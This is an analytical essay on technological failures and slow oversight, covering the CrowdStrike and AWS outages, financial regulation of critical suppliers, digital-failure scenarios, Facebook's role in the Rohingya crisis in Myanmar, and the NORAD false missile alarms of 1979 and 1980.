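Airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day. TechRadar's *Global Windows outage plunged banks, airlines, and more into chaos* (2024) describes grounded flights at Delta and United, failures at five airlines serving Narita airport near Tokyo, and a passenger in India with a handwritten boarding pass. Delta was the worst affected airline. Its staff had to reset about 40,000 servers, its crew-scheduling system could not catch up, and it cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days. Delta put its loss at about 500 million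 dollars and sued CrowdStrike, which blamed the airline's ageing technology and slow response. Those problems plausibly explain why Delta's disruption lasted longer than that of other large airlines, but they did not cause the outage.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, cancelled all non-urgent surgery and appointments for the day, according to a notice quoted in IBM's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*. Many family doctors in England lost access to their appointment and records system. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who had been scanning hospital networks from outside, later reported signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. CrowdStrike rejected the study because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software. The objection is fair, but the timing makes it unlikely that most of the disruption was a coincidence.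 The study did not measure harm to patients.

Some banks closed for the day, and staff at others could not log in. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, concluded in autumn 2024 that firms that knew their suppliers well had generally coped better. This is modest evidence for oversight, because British regulators already required banks to identify their most important services and plan for losing them.

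Most of the loss estimates come from the insurance industry. The insurer Parametrix estimated within a week that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost 5.4 billion dollars, including about 1.9 billion in health care and 1.15 billion in banking. Parametrix's chief executive put the worldwide loss at around 15 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that specialised cyber policies would pay between 400 million and 1.5 billion. These figures come from quick models, not audited accounts, and Parametrix sells insurance against cloud outages. Even 15 billion dollars is only 15% of the threshold for a catastrophic loss.

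### Earlier warnings

CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months, but security updates had disabled computers before. In April 2010, an update from the security company McAfee wrongly flagged a vital Windows file as a virus, causing computers in hospitals, schools and businesses to restart repeatedly. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer at the time, co-founded CrowdStrike the following year and was running it in 2024.

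In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The attack, known as NotPetya, spread to companies worldwide and cost about 10 billion dollars, by an American government estimate. Like McAfee's faulty update, it passed through a channel that customers trusted and rarely checked.

No public authority had the job of checking how security companies release updates. CrowdStrike could have fixed its release process at any time, and Microsoft could have made staged releases a condition of certification. A rule requiring staged releases would have been practical, because CrowdStrike already released its sensor software in stages. Machines crashed soon after receiving the faulty file, so a short trial on a small group would have revealed the problem. Such a short delay would also have limited customers' exposure to new attacks, a possible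 objection to the rule.

### Did Brussels open the kernel?

Microsoft suggested that an undertaking it gave the European Commission in 2009 was a cause of the outage. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the undertaking prevented the company from walling off Windows as Apple had walled off the Mac. Brussels Signal's *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage* (2024) describes it as a promise of complete access to the kernel, made to settle a competition complaint. If Microsoft is right, the outage resulted partly from regulation rather than from a lack of it.

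The undertaking was narrower than that description. Agence Europe's *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout* explains that Microsoft agreed to give outside security companies the same level of access to Windows as it had itself. The clause quoted in Vumetric's *EU gave CrowdStrike the keys to the Windows kernel, claims Microsoft* (2024) concerns the interfaces through which programs call on Windows. *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown* suggests that the Commission was responding to Microsoft's launch of its own security products, which competed with those of long-established firms. A promise of equal access stops Microsoft from keeping its own product in the kernel while expelling its rivals, but still lets it move every product out, including its own.

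The Commission made much the same point. Its spokesperson said that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and to adapt its security within competition law, and that the company had never raised security concerns about the undertaking, before or after the outage (Windows Report, *The European Commission doesn't see itself responsible for Microsoft's IT outage*). In September 2024, the Commission's top competition official repeated the argument (Crofts and Hirst, *Antitrust law is no impediment to Microsoft's IT security, EU Commission says*, 2024).

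The Commission has the better case. In 2019 Apple introduced an interface that lets security products watch a Mac from outside the kernel, and then phased out their kernel access. Within days of the outage Microsoft itself was encouraging developers to rely less on the kernel, in a statement reproduced by Directions on Microsoft (2024). The undertaking did not prevent Microsoft from announcing a trial in June 2025 of an interface outside the kernel for security companies, including CrowdStrike, or from requiring companies in its security partner programme to release updates in stages.

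Microsoft's complaint has some merit, though. Building a shared interface good enough for every competitor is harder than closing the kernel, and CrowdStrike said in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver. The undertaking may have made the safer design slower and more expensive, but it had nothing to do with the missing bounds check or the decision to send the file to everyone at once.

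### Five years to reach the suppliers

Financial regulators worried about shared suppliers well before 2024. A bank that moves its systems to the cloud remains responsible for them, but its supervisor has traditionally had little power over the cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for more than 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group. Their data centres are probably more reliable than most banks' own server rooms, so it makes sense for each bank to use them. But an outage at one provider could disrupt many banks on the same day.

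The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for how financial firms manage their technology and puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight. Britain has a separate regime for what it calls critical third parties. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) traces it to a conclusion by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee.

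| Stage | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Official acknowledgement | Commission's proposal, September 2020 | Financial Policy Committee's conclusion, 2021 |
| Legislation | December 2022 | June 2023 |
| Rules begin to apply | 17 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 |
| First suppliers designated | 18 November 2025: 19 companies | 10 July 2026, effective 13 July: four companies |

Both regimes took about five years to reach their first supplier. The British rules apply only to companies that the Treasury has formally designated, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, so they bound nobody for their first 18 months. The Treasury had expected each designation to take about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, so a supplier could have been under supervision by the middle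 of 2025. The delay is an enforcement lag, though the Treasury could defend its caution by saying that it was consulting companies that had never faced a financial regulator.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the European supervisors collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then judged how important each supplier was, which critical functions it supported and how easily firms could replace it. Regulators had no such record of private derivatives in 2008. The list of designated providers covers cloud companies, data centres, networks and specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). It includes Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

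The European overseers can inspect a supplier and fine it for withholding information. But they can only recommend changes to how it runs its services, and a supplier that disagrees has to explain why. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using the supplier, but this is hard to do when a regulator has declared it difficult to replace.

British regulators can make and enforce binding rules for certain European subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that this oversight covers only the services these companies provide to the financial sector, and that the Treasury may add other companies.

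CrowdStrike is on neither of these first lists. In Britain the legal test is whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The CrowdStrike outage did neither, so leaving the company out is consistent with the law. But hospitals and airlines suffered at least as much as banks, and their regulators had no comparable regime. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, pointed out that organisations relied on a few security companies and that many had no plan for a large outage. In November 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would let regulators designate critical suppliers to other essential services, including health care.

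### The AWS outage of October 2025

An AWS outage tested these arrangements on 20 October 2025, when the British rules were in force but no company was subject to them. It began in northern Virginia, AWS's oldest and busiest data centre region. Two copies of the same program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving DynamoDB with no address. This was a race condition, the same kind of bug that silenced the alarms in Ohio in 2003.

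AWS engineers restored the address by hand in less than three hours. By then other systems had built up a backlog, and customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for most of the day. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the British tax authority's website. CyberCube's estimate of insured losses was very uncertain, ranging from 38 to 581 million dollars.

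The next day Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to the Treasury to ask why it had not designated AWS. The regime reached its first anniversary with no company designated, according to MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year with no firms*.

Earlier designation would very probably not have prevented the outage. AWS's own engineers had not found the bug, and a financial regulator would have been even less likely to find it. American bank regulators have had the power to examine banks' technology suppliers since 1962, and the fault still occurred in Virginia. Designation might have reduced the damage, because British rules require a designated company to map what its services depend on, manage changes carefully and rehearse its response to an incident. With that map, a regulator could have asked why banks in London depended on a database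 address in Virginia, and whether they could keep working without it.

The AWS outage did far less damage than CrowdStrike's because AWS could repair the fault centrally. Customers' own machines and data were intact, and most services came back without on-site repairs.

### A "digital pandemic"

The outages of 2024 and 2025 were short, and the companies whose systems failed understood them within hours. Two groups of researchers have tried to work out what a longer outage would look like.

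*When digital systems fail* (2026), published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), the UN's disaster-risk office and the university Sciences Po, uses "digital pandemic" to mean a large, escalating failure of critical digital systems. Its three scenarios all have physical causes.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Effects | Limit on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | As strong as the largest on record, in 1859; 16 to 20 hours' warning, on which most organisations do not act | Satellite timing fails within two hours, so payment systems reject transactions; widespread blackouts follow | 12 to 18 months to replace each damaged transformer |
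| Heatwave | 42°C, with the grid at 97% of capacity and data centres overheating | A health data system is down for 31 hours; emergency responses take 34% longer; mobile capacity falls to 12% for four hours | Cooling and backup power |
| Undersea cables | Several cables break at once; satellites can carry about 8% of normal traffic | Payment clearing stops after 48 hours; ports slow by 60%; the region spends weeks without the internet | Repair ships nine and 18 days away |

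The study draws on real events, such as the 2022 volcanic eruption that broke Tonga's only international cable and cut the country off for five weeks. But its scenarios use illustrative figures and include no death tolls, and no outside reviewers assessed the work before publication. It gives odds only for a solar storm on the scale of 1859, ranging from under 2% to about 12% in the next decade, depending on the statistical model.

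According to ITU, knock-on effects cause up to 89% of the digital disruption from natural hazards, and ten times as many people can be affected as were initially exposed. The paper cited for these figures, by Evelyn Mühlhofer and colleagues, covers storms and floods, and its title refers to a fivefold increase in risk. It is good evidence that failures spread from one kind of infrastructure to another, but weak evidence about software.

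ITU also counts a software bug among the routine failures that well-designed systems can absorb. They usually can, because a backup takes over when one machine fails, but on 19 July 2024 the backups could not take over because they ran Falcon too. A scenario that started with a shared program might therefore spread faster than any of these three, although the physical damage in the solar storm would take much longer to repair.

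### An attack on payments

In October 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which attackers compromise a major payments system used by financial firms, disrupting businesses around the world. Its three versions, of increasing severity, cost the world economy between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years. The headline figure of $3.5 trillion is an average weighted by likelihood, and it is close to the bottom of the range because the milder versions are more likely. The United States loses the most, about $1.1 trillion, followed by China with $470 billion and Japan with $200 billion.

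These figures measure the shortfall in world output against a forecast, and they depend on how long the disruption lasts and how quickly confidence returns. Some of the missing spending might only be delayed. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its members sell cyber insurance. Still, the 3.5 trillion would be well under 1% of five years of world output, so it isn't an absurd estimate for a payments failure that spreads across continents.

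Payment systems can be harder to restore than the computers Falcon crashed, which still had their files and could be repaired by deleting the faulty one. If attackers quietly alter payment records, banks have to establish which balances are right before they resume, because restarting too early would spread the errors. Central banks can lend to a bank that runs out of money, but lending would not correct its records.

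### What recovery depends on

Organisations recover fastest when they have a clean copy of their systems that the failure could not reach. The shipping company Maersk had one after the NotPetya attack only because a power cut had disconnected a server in Ghana. The attack wiped out all its other servers for managing users and permissions. With that copy, Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. A rule requiring an offline copy would have been a cheap way to avoid depending on luck.

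Physical repairs depend on spare parts and specialists. In ITU's cable scenario, operators must also agree on terms with a ship's owner and get permission from several coastal states. No single authority can order the repair, which makes this a case of scattered responsibility. Staff need a way to work in the meantime, but ITU argues that hospitals and banks have let paper procedures lapse. A drill would show whether those procedures still work. The handwritten boarding pass in India suggests that some do on a small scale.

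Recovery can also depend on money. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, 2026) describes the collapse of UKCloud, a British cloud company that served public bodies. A court ordered its closure in October 2022, and the government provided 20 million pounds to keep it running while customers left. By February 2023 all the customers had moved, reportedly without unexpected disruption. The government could afford those four months because UKCloud was small. AWS's customers could not all move in four months because other providers would not have enough spare capacity.

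Wee adds that a customer of an AI company may be able to take its data but not the model, and that a replacement may need testing before anyone relies on it. The EU's rules on switching between cloud providers help customers move their data, but do less for services that only one company can provide.

### Against the two thresholds

On its own figures, the payments scenario is a catastrophic loss. Its mildest version costs 22 times the 100-billion-dollar threshold, so it would still cross the threshold if the estimate were 20 times too high. The solar storm crosses it too. A 2013 assessment for Lloyd's, which ITU cites, put the cost to North America alone at 0.6 to 2.6 trillion dollars, mostly from the loss of electricity. ITU gives no total cost for the heatwave or the cable break. If an outage like CrowdStrike's cost 15 billion dollars, one about seven times as costly would also cross the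 threshold. The same kind of bug would be enough if the supplier were larger or the file destroyed data as it crashed each machine.

None of these scenarios gives a reason to expect more than a million deaths. The European heatwave of 2003 killed over 70,000 people, so reaching a million would take about 14 such disasters. Failed alerts and missing medical records would add to a heatwave's death toll, but nobody has estimated by how much. The threshold for a global catastrophe, 800 million deaths, is even harder to reach, because a digital failure leaves farms, roads, buildings and most people's skills intact. The solar storm comes closest to an exception. If damaged transformers left whole regions without electricity for months, water and food supplies would also fail, and the number of deaths would depend on how quickly countries outside those regions could send help.

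## Social media: Facebook in Myanmar, 2012 to 2018

In Myanmar the army used Facebook, which was working normally, to harm people deliberately, whereas nobody intended the outages of 2024 and 2025. Its victims were the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, whom the government denies citizenship. In 2017 soldiers drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. By then, activists had been warning Facebook for almost four years that people were using it to spread hatred of Muslims.

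### A country comes online

Myanmar's military rulers had kept telephones scarce. In 2010 a SIM card from the state monopoly cost more than the average person earned in a year. A partly civilian government took office in 2011 and cut the price. In 2013 it chose two foreign operators, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar, which opened their networks in the second half of 2014. The subscription figures below are rounded from the UN telecommunications agency's data. They count SIM cards rather than people, and some people own two.

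| Year | Typical price of a SIM card | Mobile subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 1,500 dollars | 0.6 million |
| 2012 | About 250 dollars | 3.7 million |
| 2013 | Under 2 dollars, but only by lottery | 6.8 million |
| 2014 | About 1.50 dollars | 29 million |
| 2015 | About 1.50 dollars | 41 million |
| 2016 | About 1.50 dollars | 50 million |

Subscriptions more than quadrupled in 2014. Most of the new users had never been online, and phone shops often installed Facebook and opened an account for them. By 2018 about 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

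Parliament passed a new telecommunications law in October 2013, before the foreign networks opened, so the pacing problem, the idea that technology outruns the law, only partly describes these years. The law provided for an independent regulator within two years, but the government never set one up, and the ministry kept control. The law also made online defamation a crime, a provision the authorities used against journalists and critics. Myanmar had no data protection law.

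Facebook had no office in Myanmar. In 2014 its only reviewer who could read Burmese was a contractor in Dublin, and a second reviewer started in early 2015. Software couldn't make up for the shortage because most phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese in Zawgyi, a local format that is incompatible with the international standard and caused errors in automatic tools. As late as 2018, Facebook's translation feature translated a post urging readers to kill every Muslim they saw as a sentence about a rainbow.

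### The warnings

The journalists Steve Stecklow and Timothy McLaughlin separately reconstructed most of these warnings in 2018.

| Date | Warning | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker, told a Facebook vice-president about hate speech and fake accounts | Put her in touch with other staff, none of whom, she said, could deal with the problem |
| March 2014 | Matthew Schissler, an aid worker, told staff about a page that called for the genocide of Muslims | Set up a private group where activists could report posts |
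| July 2014 | Two people died in riots in Mandalay after a false rape accusation spread on Facebook | Promised to hurry the Burmese translation of its rules, which appeared in September 2015 |
| March and May 2015 | Schissler and David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, spoke at Facebook's headquarters; Madden compared its possible role to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide | Added a few Burmese-speaking reviewers |
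| September 2017 | Local groups reported chain messages telling Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was about to attack | Stopped the messages after several days; its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised in April 2018 for the slow response |
| March 2018 | UN investigators blamed social media for stirring up conflict | Hired dozens more reviewers and, in August, banned the army's commander |

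Facebook receives complaints from activists in many countries and can't treat each one as a forecast of mass killing. But the Mandalay riots gave it reason to take the warnings about Myanmar seriously, and it still took 14 months to deliver the promised translation of its rules. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough".

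Once Facebook gave the problem money and attention, it acted quickly, using measures that were already technically possible in 2015. On 27 August 2018, the day UN investigators published their main findings, it removed 18 accounts and 52 pages with a combined following of almost 12 million, and banned Min Aung Hlaing, the army's commander-in-chief. By November about 100 people were reviewing posts in Burmese, and in December Facebook removed hundreds more pages.

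### The army's pages and the violence of 2017

The army ran many Facebook pages that did not carry its name. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on the operation. They built up followings for pages about pop stars, models and national heroes, then used the pages to spread propaganda. Facebook preserved data that year (Facebook, 2018) and later gave it to UN investigators. In 2024 the investigators linked 43 pages to the army and counted more than 10,000 hateful posts made on them in the second half of 2017.

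On 25 August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked at least 30 security posts. Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations the same day. Soldiers shot villagers, raped women and burned houses, sometimes with people inside. In a Facebook post a few days into the campaign, Min Aung Hlaing described the Rohingya as a long-standing problem that earlier governments had failed to finish dealing with.

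The UN Human Rights Council had set up an independent fact-finding mission that March. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, told the council in September 2018 that at least 10,000 people had died and three-quarters of a million had fled (UN Geneva (2018)). The mission also counted 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed. The death toll is an estimate because Myanmar repeatedly refused the investigators visas, according to Time, and they had to rely on interviews, documents and satellite images. A survey of refugees by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières found that at least 6,700 people had died violently in the first month, which makes the mission's figure plausible.

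### Did Facebook cause the violence?

Darusman made the strongest claim in March 2018, when he said that social media had played a "determining role" (Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018)). The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar was more careful in its report that August. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate and the company's response as "slow and ineffective", but asked for an independent study of whether posts had led to violence, according to SBS. The mission also complained that Facebook could not supply figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar, which anyone outside the company would need to do that study.

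Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR did the work between May and September 2018 and kept editorial control. In *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR blames a minority of users for trying to incite violence, in a country where most people were still learning to judge what they read online. BSR did not estimate how much violence these users caused. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that news outlets reported the assessment as a confession, although its findings were much milder.

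A sceptic can argue that the army did not need Facebook to drive out the Rohingya. It had driven out some 200,000 in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, when almost nobody in the country had a telephone. In 2012, when there were about seven mobile subscriptions per hundred people, fighting between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine killed around 200 people and displaced some 140,000. On this view, soldiers in 2017 followed orders that did not depend on what was popular on Facebook.

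This argument is convincing about the soldiers but less so about the local Buddhist civilians who joined in some of the killing and burning. Propaganda may also have made the expulsions popular among people far from Rakhine, which would have reduced the political risk to the generals.

The best evidence of social media's effect on civilians comes from elsewhere. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, two economists, studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in over 4,000 German municipalities between 2015 and early 2017. Their paper, *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, appeared in a journal in 2021. They measured hostility online by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland, a party opposed to immigration. As one gauge of how much each town used Facebook, they counted local followers of the German page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. In simplified form, they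 estimated

attacks in a town in a week = β × (the town's Facebook use × that week's anti-refugee posts) + town effect + week effect + error

The town effect controls for lasting differences between places, such as poverty or a far-right tradition. The week effect controls for national events, such as a terrorist attack, that might raise hostility everywhere at once. β is therefore positive only if attacks rise more in towns with heavy Facebook use than in other towns during weeks with many such posts, which is what Müller and Schwarz found.

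Heavy users of Facebook might react more strongly to the same news for reasons unrelated to Facebook. To check, the economists looked at internet faults and Facebook outages, which have nothing to do with refugees. During these interruptions, most of the extra attacks in heavy-use towns disappeared. They estimated that the effect accounted for about a tenth of all attacks. The measure of Facebook use is crude and there were few national outages, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

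Two other studies examined conditions closer to Myanmar's than the German study did. In 2019 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that a Russian social network increased ethnic hate crime only in cities where nationalists already had strong support, as they did in Rakhine. In 2014 David Yanagizawa-Drott published a study of the state-organised Rwandan genocide of 1994, comparing villages that could receive a hate radio station with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about a tenth of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts.

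No comparable study exists for Myanmar. On this evidence, Facebook probably drew more civilians into the violence and made it easier for the army to justify, but it is unlikely to have determined whether the army attacked. Darusman's description of its role as "determining" goes further than the evidence supports.

### What the courts have decided

The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in November 2019. On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had found a state responsible for that crime. The court considered an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths supported by the evidence but did not set a total (Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026)). Ten thousand deaths would be about 1.2% of the 815,000 Rohingya who had lived in northern Rakhine. The court also cited estimates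 of up to 2,109 deaths among children under five (WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026)).

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice found that the army had organised a Facebook network to portray the Rohingya as a threat, and counted this among the evidence that the army meant to destroy them, according to Aceris Law. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the state had presented the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat". But the judges rejected the separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide (Mail & Guardian, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026). They could use the posts as evidence of the army's aims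 without deciding whether the posts had led anyone to kill.

According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the six dissenting judges thought that the evidence, even if fully proven, did not establish genocidal intent because it did not rule out other aims. They also thought that the majority had blurred the line between genocide and the forced expulsion of a people. Myanmar's government called the ruling "not fair" and pointed to the split among the judges (Khaleej Times' *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling is 'not fair'* (2026)). The judgment is binding, but the court cannot enforce it. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the court ordered Myanmar to compensate the victims and let the refugees return safely.

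Meta, Facebook's parent company, was not a party to that case, but two Rohingya women sued it in California in 2021, arguing that its algorithms had contributed to attacks on their villages. The first court dismissed the suit because they had missed a two-year filing deadline. On 28 April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on the ground that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act barred the claims, according to Curley (2026), in *9th Circ. Finds Section 230 Blocks Meta Genocide Claims*. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from most liability for what their users post, and the same court had applied it in earlier rulings to algorithms that promote posts.

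The judges criticised the breadth of that protection. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) complains that they raised the issue unprompted when they could have ruled on the deadline alone. The judges also refused to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no such immunity. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Neither ruling decided whether Facebook had contributed to the violence. Section 230 may matter less abroad. In April 2025 the High Court of Kenya decided that it could hear a suit accusing Meta of promoting posts that led to killings in Ethiopia.

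### Whose lag?

The fault in Myanmar was that Facebook promoted whatever held people's attention, in a language that almost nobody at the company could read. Its managers had evidence of the danger from November 2013. Zuckerberg's apology in April 2018 can reasonably be taken as the company's acknowledgement, so its recognition lag was about four years and five months. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2016 alone, mobile subscriptions in Myanmar grew more than sevenfold.

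Facebook could have acted at any time, since its own rules already banned hate speech and fake accounts, but no government compelled it to apply them in Myanmar. American law had protected platforms since 1996, a deliberate choice by Congress, like its decision in 2000 to keep derivatives away from regulators. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, but only for users in the EU. Facebook's measures in 2018 were voluntary, so the company could withdraw them. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) argues that social media companies have since cut back moderation while hatred of Rohingya refugees surges in other Southeast Asian countries, and that governments must now force them to act. *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026), a statement by the digital-rights group Myanmar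 Internet Project, also urges platforms not to repeat their failures.

The army knew about the hateful posts because its own staff were writing them. "Lag" is therefore the wrong word for its role, since the term applies to an authority that will act against a hazard once it recognises it. Faster lawmaking or a stronger regulator would have given more power to a government that had blocked Facebook during the Mandalay riots and prosecuted its critics for their posts. The army blocked Facebook within days of seizing power in February 2021.

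Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government, which took office in 2016, could not have stopped the operations because the constitution left the army in charge of the soldiers, the police and the borders. It could have set up the promised regulator or spoken against the propaganda, but the UN mission concluded that it had let hate speech thrive. Its ministers also publicly denied the atrocities, which seems worse than delay.

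Timely oversight of Facebook would have helped a little, but it would not have stopped the soldiers. With enough Burmese-speaking reviewers, the company could probably have found many of the army's disguised pages before August 2017, and removing them might have kept some civilians out of the violence. Other governments had a better chance of stopping the soldiers through sanctions or prosecutions, but according to SBS, Myanmar's ally China limited what the UN Security Council could do.

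Neither Facebook nor any authority stopped the harm from growing. Bangladesh let the refugees in, and more than 700,000 of the 815,000 Rohingya in northern Rakhine had escaped across the border by the time the operations wound down. If Bangladesh had kept its border closed, many more would probably have died.

Ten thousand deaths is 1% of the lower threshold for a catastrophe. However, states have killed more than a million people several times, including in the Holocaust, and Cambodia's rulers caused some 1.5 to 2 million deaths in the 1970s. An organised campaign of killing could therefore pass that threshold much more easily than a software failure could. If a platform contributed a tenth of the deaths in such a campaign, as the radio station may have done in Rwanda, that would be 100,000 deaths for every million people killed.

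## Nuclear warning: the false alarms of 1979 and 1980

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built computer systems to warn their leaders of incoming missiles. A fault in such a system could start a nuclear war, the most direct route from a computer error to a global catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Other modellers expect much less soot, but the war would still cross the upper threshold even if the estimate were six times too high.

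### How a warning reached the president

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, operated the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. NORAD's computers combined these reports and sent the result to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a backup site in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main radar for submarine missiles also sent their data straight to all four posts. Missiles from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and those from submarines could take much less.

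Officers handled a possible attack in three steps, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate. Duty officers first held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a missile attack conference, included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

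The first step, a display conference, was routine, with 1,544 held in 1979 about harmless events and 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the second step between October 1979 and June 1980. In the first, on 3 October, an old rocket falling out of orbit appeared on a radar in Oregon as a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

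### 9 November 1979

Five weeks later NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Data from a simulated attack, which engineers were using to test the computers, had leaked into the live system. It was realistic enough that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise it as false.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memorandum, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's formal assessment eight minutes after the data appeared.

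By then ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had left without him. Crews in the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on "full alert". "Full alert" is probably too strong, but Brown had reason to reassure the president, and the New York Times reported a low-level alert at missile bases, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

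After four months of tests, NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the 1979 failure, and its commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). The popular explanation is that somebody loaded the wrong tape.

### A chip that wrote twos

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The durations below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Brown sent to Carter on 7 June.

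| Date | What SAC's screen showed | Response | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles | None | 6 seconds |
| 3 June | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | Bomber crews started their engines; the Pacific commander's airborne post took off | 32 minutes, until the conference ended |
| 6 June | About 2,000 missiles | Bomber crews started their engines | 17 minutes, until SAC's alert ended |

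Officers doubted the data within minutes because the sensors had again detected nothing, the numbers changed at random, and displays at different posts showed different numbers. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose screen was clear because its data bypassed the faulty chip. This was reassuring, but it also meant that NORAD could not see the false data it was sending to everyone else.

The alarm of 6 June occurred after NORAD put its computers back into the arrangement of 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error and find the fault. NORAD had added software to catch the error, but it did not do so in time, and for the second time in seven months a test sent a false attack warning to the command posts.

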